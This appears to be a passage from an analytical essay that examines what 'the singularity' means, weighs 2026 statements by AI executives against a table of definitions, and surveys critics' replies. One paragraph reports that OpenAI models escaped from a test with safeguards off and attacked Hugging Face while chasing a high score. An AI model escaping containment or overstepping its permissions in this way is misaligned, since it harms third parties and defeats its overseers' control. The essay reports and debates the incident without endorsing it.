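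The question also replaces "cannot continue" with "did not continue". People might give up paid work because they no longer need the money, which would change human affairs without being forced on them. A different problem arises if machines kill everyone, because the World Bank would then publish no figures and the question would never resolve as yes. A forecaster who thinks this likely should give the question a low probability, even though extinction would make the original sentence fully true.

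Each revision to the definition also excludes some future that a believer would have accepted as a singularity. If the revised prediction fails, that is weaker evidence against the original claim, because even growth of 25 per cent a year for a decade would count as a failure.

Forecasters can capture some of what a single question misses by asking several. They might ask separately about world output, who directs AI research, a fixed list of tasks, and how fast forecast errors are growing. Someone who gives a 50 per cent chance to a singularity by 2045, but less than 5 per cent to "yes" on each of these questions, would have to explain what they expect to see.

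### The statements of 2026

Several heads of AI companies used the word "singularity" in 2026 without giving any such conditions. On 20 May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", and according to Shivam he described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal for it. Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity" in an interview that the podcast Relentless released three days later. ABC News reports that he added that this was the moment he and others used to talk about at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way".

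Whether Musk and Altman were right depends on which definition one gives them.

| What "the singularity" means | Was the world in it in July 2026? |
|---|---|
| Some measure of progress has become infinite | No |
| A machine far surpasses people in every intellectual activity | No |
| People have merged with machines and multiplied their intelligence | No |
| World output grows by 30 per cent a year | No |
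| AI improves AI and nobody directs the work | No |
| AI has doubled the pace of AI progress | Possibly, at one company |
| Forecasts are no better than guesses | Nobody has shown this |
| AI helps people to build better AI | Yes |
| A gradual change has begun that will look large in a few decades | Nobody can tell yet |

They are clearly right only if the singularity is defined as AI helping people to build better AI. On a generous reading, that has been true since engineers first used computers to design computers.

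Hassabis's statement is harder to refute. Foothills come before a mountain, so he was denying that the singularity had arrived, and if he and Musk meant the same thing by the word, they can't both be right. But he didn't say how high the mountain was or how far away. If AI progress stopped in 2030, he could still say that the foothills were wide. Marcus called Hassabis's version "safer", and it is safer because it claims less.

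### What Altman wrote in 2025

Altman had been more careful in writing. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," where takeoff means the period in which AI begins to improve itself. But he then described what he saw as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which, Shivam points out, he explicitly distinguished from a system that updates its own code without people. That narrower claim was probably true, since engineers were using AI to write code for AI and were still in charge.

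TechRadar quotes another line from the essay, "the singularity happens bit by bit". If so, people need not enter it on any particular day, and it is unclear what had changed by July 2026 to justify the "now" in Altman's remark. He had already said a year earlier that the event horizon was past.

The essay also contains forecasts that people can check. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman's expectation that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. The 2026 forecast has held up fairly well. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for decades. People can argue about how much of the insight was the model's, but they have an actual result to assess.

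### The responses

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told *Business Insider* that he didn't believe the threshold had been met and didn't think Altman believed it either. Shivam gives his reason, which is that a month earlier Altman had said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If Altman expects AI to do a fraction of the work in 2028, he can't believe that it already does all of it. This is a good argument if "singularity" means that AI improves itself without people. It doesn't apply to the gentler meaning in Altman's essay, though under that meaning his remark wasn't news.

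Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who has long warned that people may be unable to control advanced AI, answered that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". He is right for every sense of the term that involves a feedback loop or a threshold, since steady exponential growth can be very rapid without either.

Of the people Shivam cites from *Business Insider*, only the writer James Barrat agreed with Altman. Barrat said AI had "slipped from our control", citing the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Marcus replies that a person at OpenAI started the test with the usual safeguards off, and that people can still shut these systems down if they want to. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge told *Fortune* that the models never gave up the goal they had been given, a high score.

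Barrat and Marcus are arguing about control, which is separate from an intelligence explosion. A machine could escape from its makers without ever improving, or design ever better successors while obeying them. Good separated the two when he wrote that his machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough. The attack may be strong evidence that AI companies can't contain their systems, but it is weak evidence that the systems are improving themselves. Similarly, a working off switch doesn't rule out an explosion.

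Marcus goes through the definitions one at a time, including an age of abundance, a merger of people with machines, a loss of foresight and Good's machine, and finds that none has been met. This is the right method, and his conclusion about those four is hard to dispute. But he leaves out the pace of AI research, the only candidate with a serious case behind it. He forecasts that no singularity will come this decade. That forecast has a deadline, but it isn't clear what would prove it wrong, because he also doubts that people will ever identify a single moment as the singularity.

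Academics who side with Altman's critics also set conditions that may not last. University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports experts who say we are not, because AI can't yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. Learning on the run would be an advance, but people could build a system that does it and see no runaway growth. Seth sets a more demanding standard, telling Live Science that the singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything". A singularity defined this way would be hard to declare too early, but "everything" has the same defect as Good's "all".

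### The case that the word is only rhetoric

A claim about the singularity may not be a prediction if its proponents won't say what would prove it wrong. The philosopher Nordmann made an early version of this argument in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). He thought that believers combined sloppy reasoning with wishful thinking, and he began by denying that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent in that time. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the arrival of computers.

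The mortality figure is strong evidence about what mattered to people. The list of inventions is weaker evidence because it depends on who draws it up, as with Kurzweil's countdown chart. In a comment on the article, one reader listed well over a hundred changes since 1957, from pacemakers to container shipping.

Nordmann's attack on extrapolation has held up better. People could send 2 bits a minute from their brains to a computer in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006. Some enthusiasts concluded that such links would match speech by 2020. Twentyfold growth every four years would have given about 180,000 letters a minute by then, more than 200 times the speed of speech. Progress was slower. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported that a woman who had lost clear speech could produce 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, less than half the speed of conversation. Nordmann was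 right to distrust the extrapolation, but he also argued that the great concentration needed to send each bit was a critical limit, and engineers got round it by reading the brain signals for attempted speech.

The most important reply came from a reader called TomC, who wrote that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, "not a necessary condition", and that the real question is whether people can build an AI that improves itself. His reply defends Good's hypothesis, which doesn't rely on any historical trend, but not Kurzweil's dates, which do.

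Other critics call the singularity "the Rapture of the nerds", after the moment when some evangelical Christians believe God will take the faithful up to heaven. Kurzweil similarly expects a sudden transformation within the lifetime of many readers and an escape from death. The resemblance is a reason to check for wishful thinking, but it concerns why people hold the belief, not whether it is true. A claim that follows a religious pattern can also be tested. The American preacher William Miller's followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and they were shown to be wrong when the day passed. The comparison fits believers such as Barrat and Yampolskiy badly, because they expect the machines to be a disaster.

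Commercial interest better explains the statements of 2026. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, told Live Science that Musk and the AI companies were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) had argued in April that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. Altman raises enormous sums from investors, and he used the podcast to contrast his hopes with the "terrifying" visions of rival companies. Translated, which announced that it had measured an approach to the singularity, sells machine translation. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips the industry buys, recently dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week, although he had said in March that AGI had effectively been achieved.

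By November, Fortune was using the word as a headline. *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), part of a Fortune package called "Welcome to the Singularity", collects statements by six well-known people, many of which had already been published elsewhere. The editors arranged the statements under three topics: whether AI can share human values, whether people can and should merge their brains with it, and whether it will be conscious. These are serious topics, but none of them concerns whether progress is self-reinforcing.

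All this is good reason to ignore an executive's announcement that the singularity has arrived, but it is not evidence about the hypothesis itself. Good and Vinge had no AI company to promote, and an idea doesn't become empty because others use its name loosely. A simple way to check whether a statement makes a real claim is to rewrite it without the word "singularity". Musk's post would then have no content. Altman's statement about larval self-improvement would keep its meaning, and so would Good's argument, which never used the word.

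In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a statement asking governments to prepare ways to slow AI development in case automated AI research begins to compound faster than institutions can follow. As Shivam describes it, the request includes a mechanism and a condition for acting, but no threshold. Without one, governments could not know when to use the measures they had prepared.
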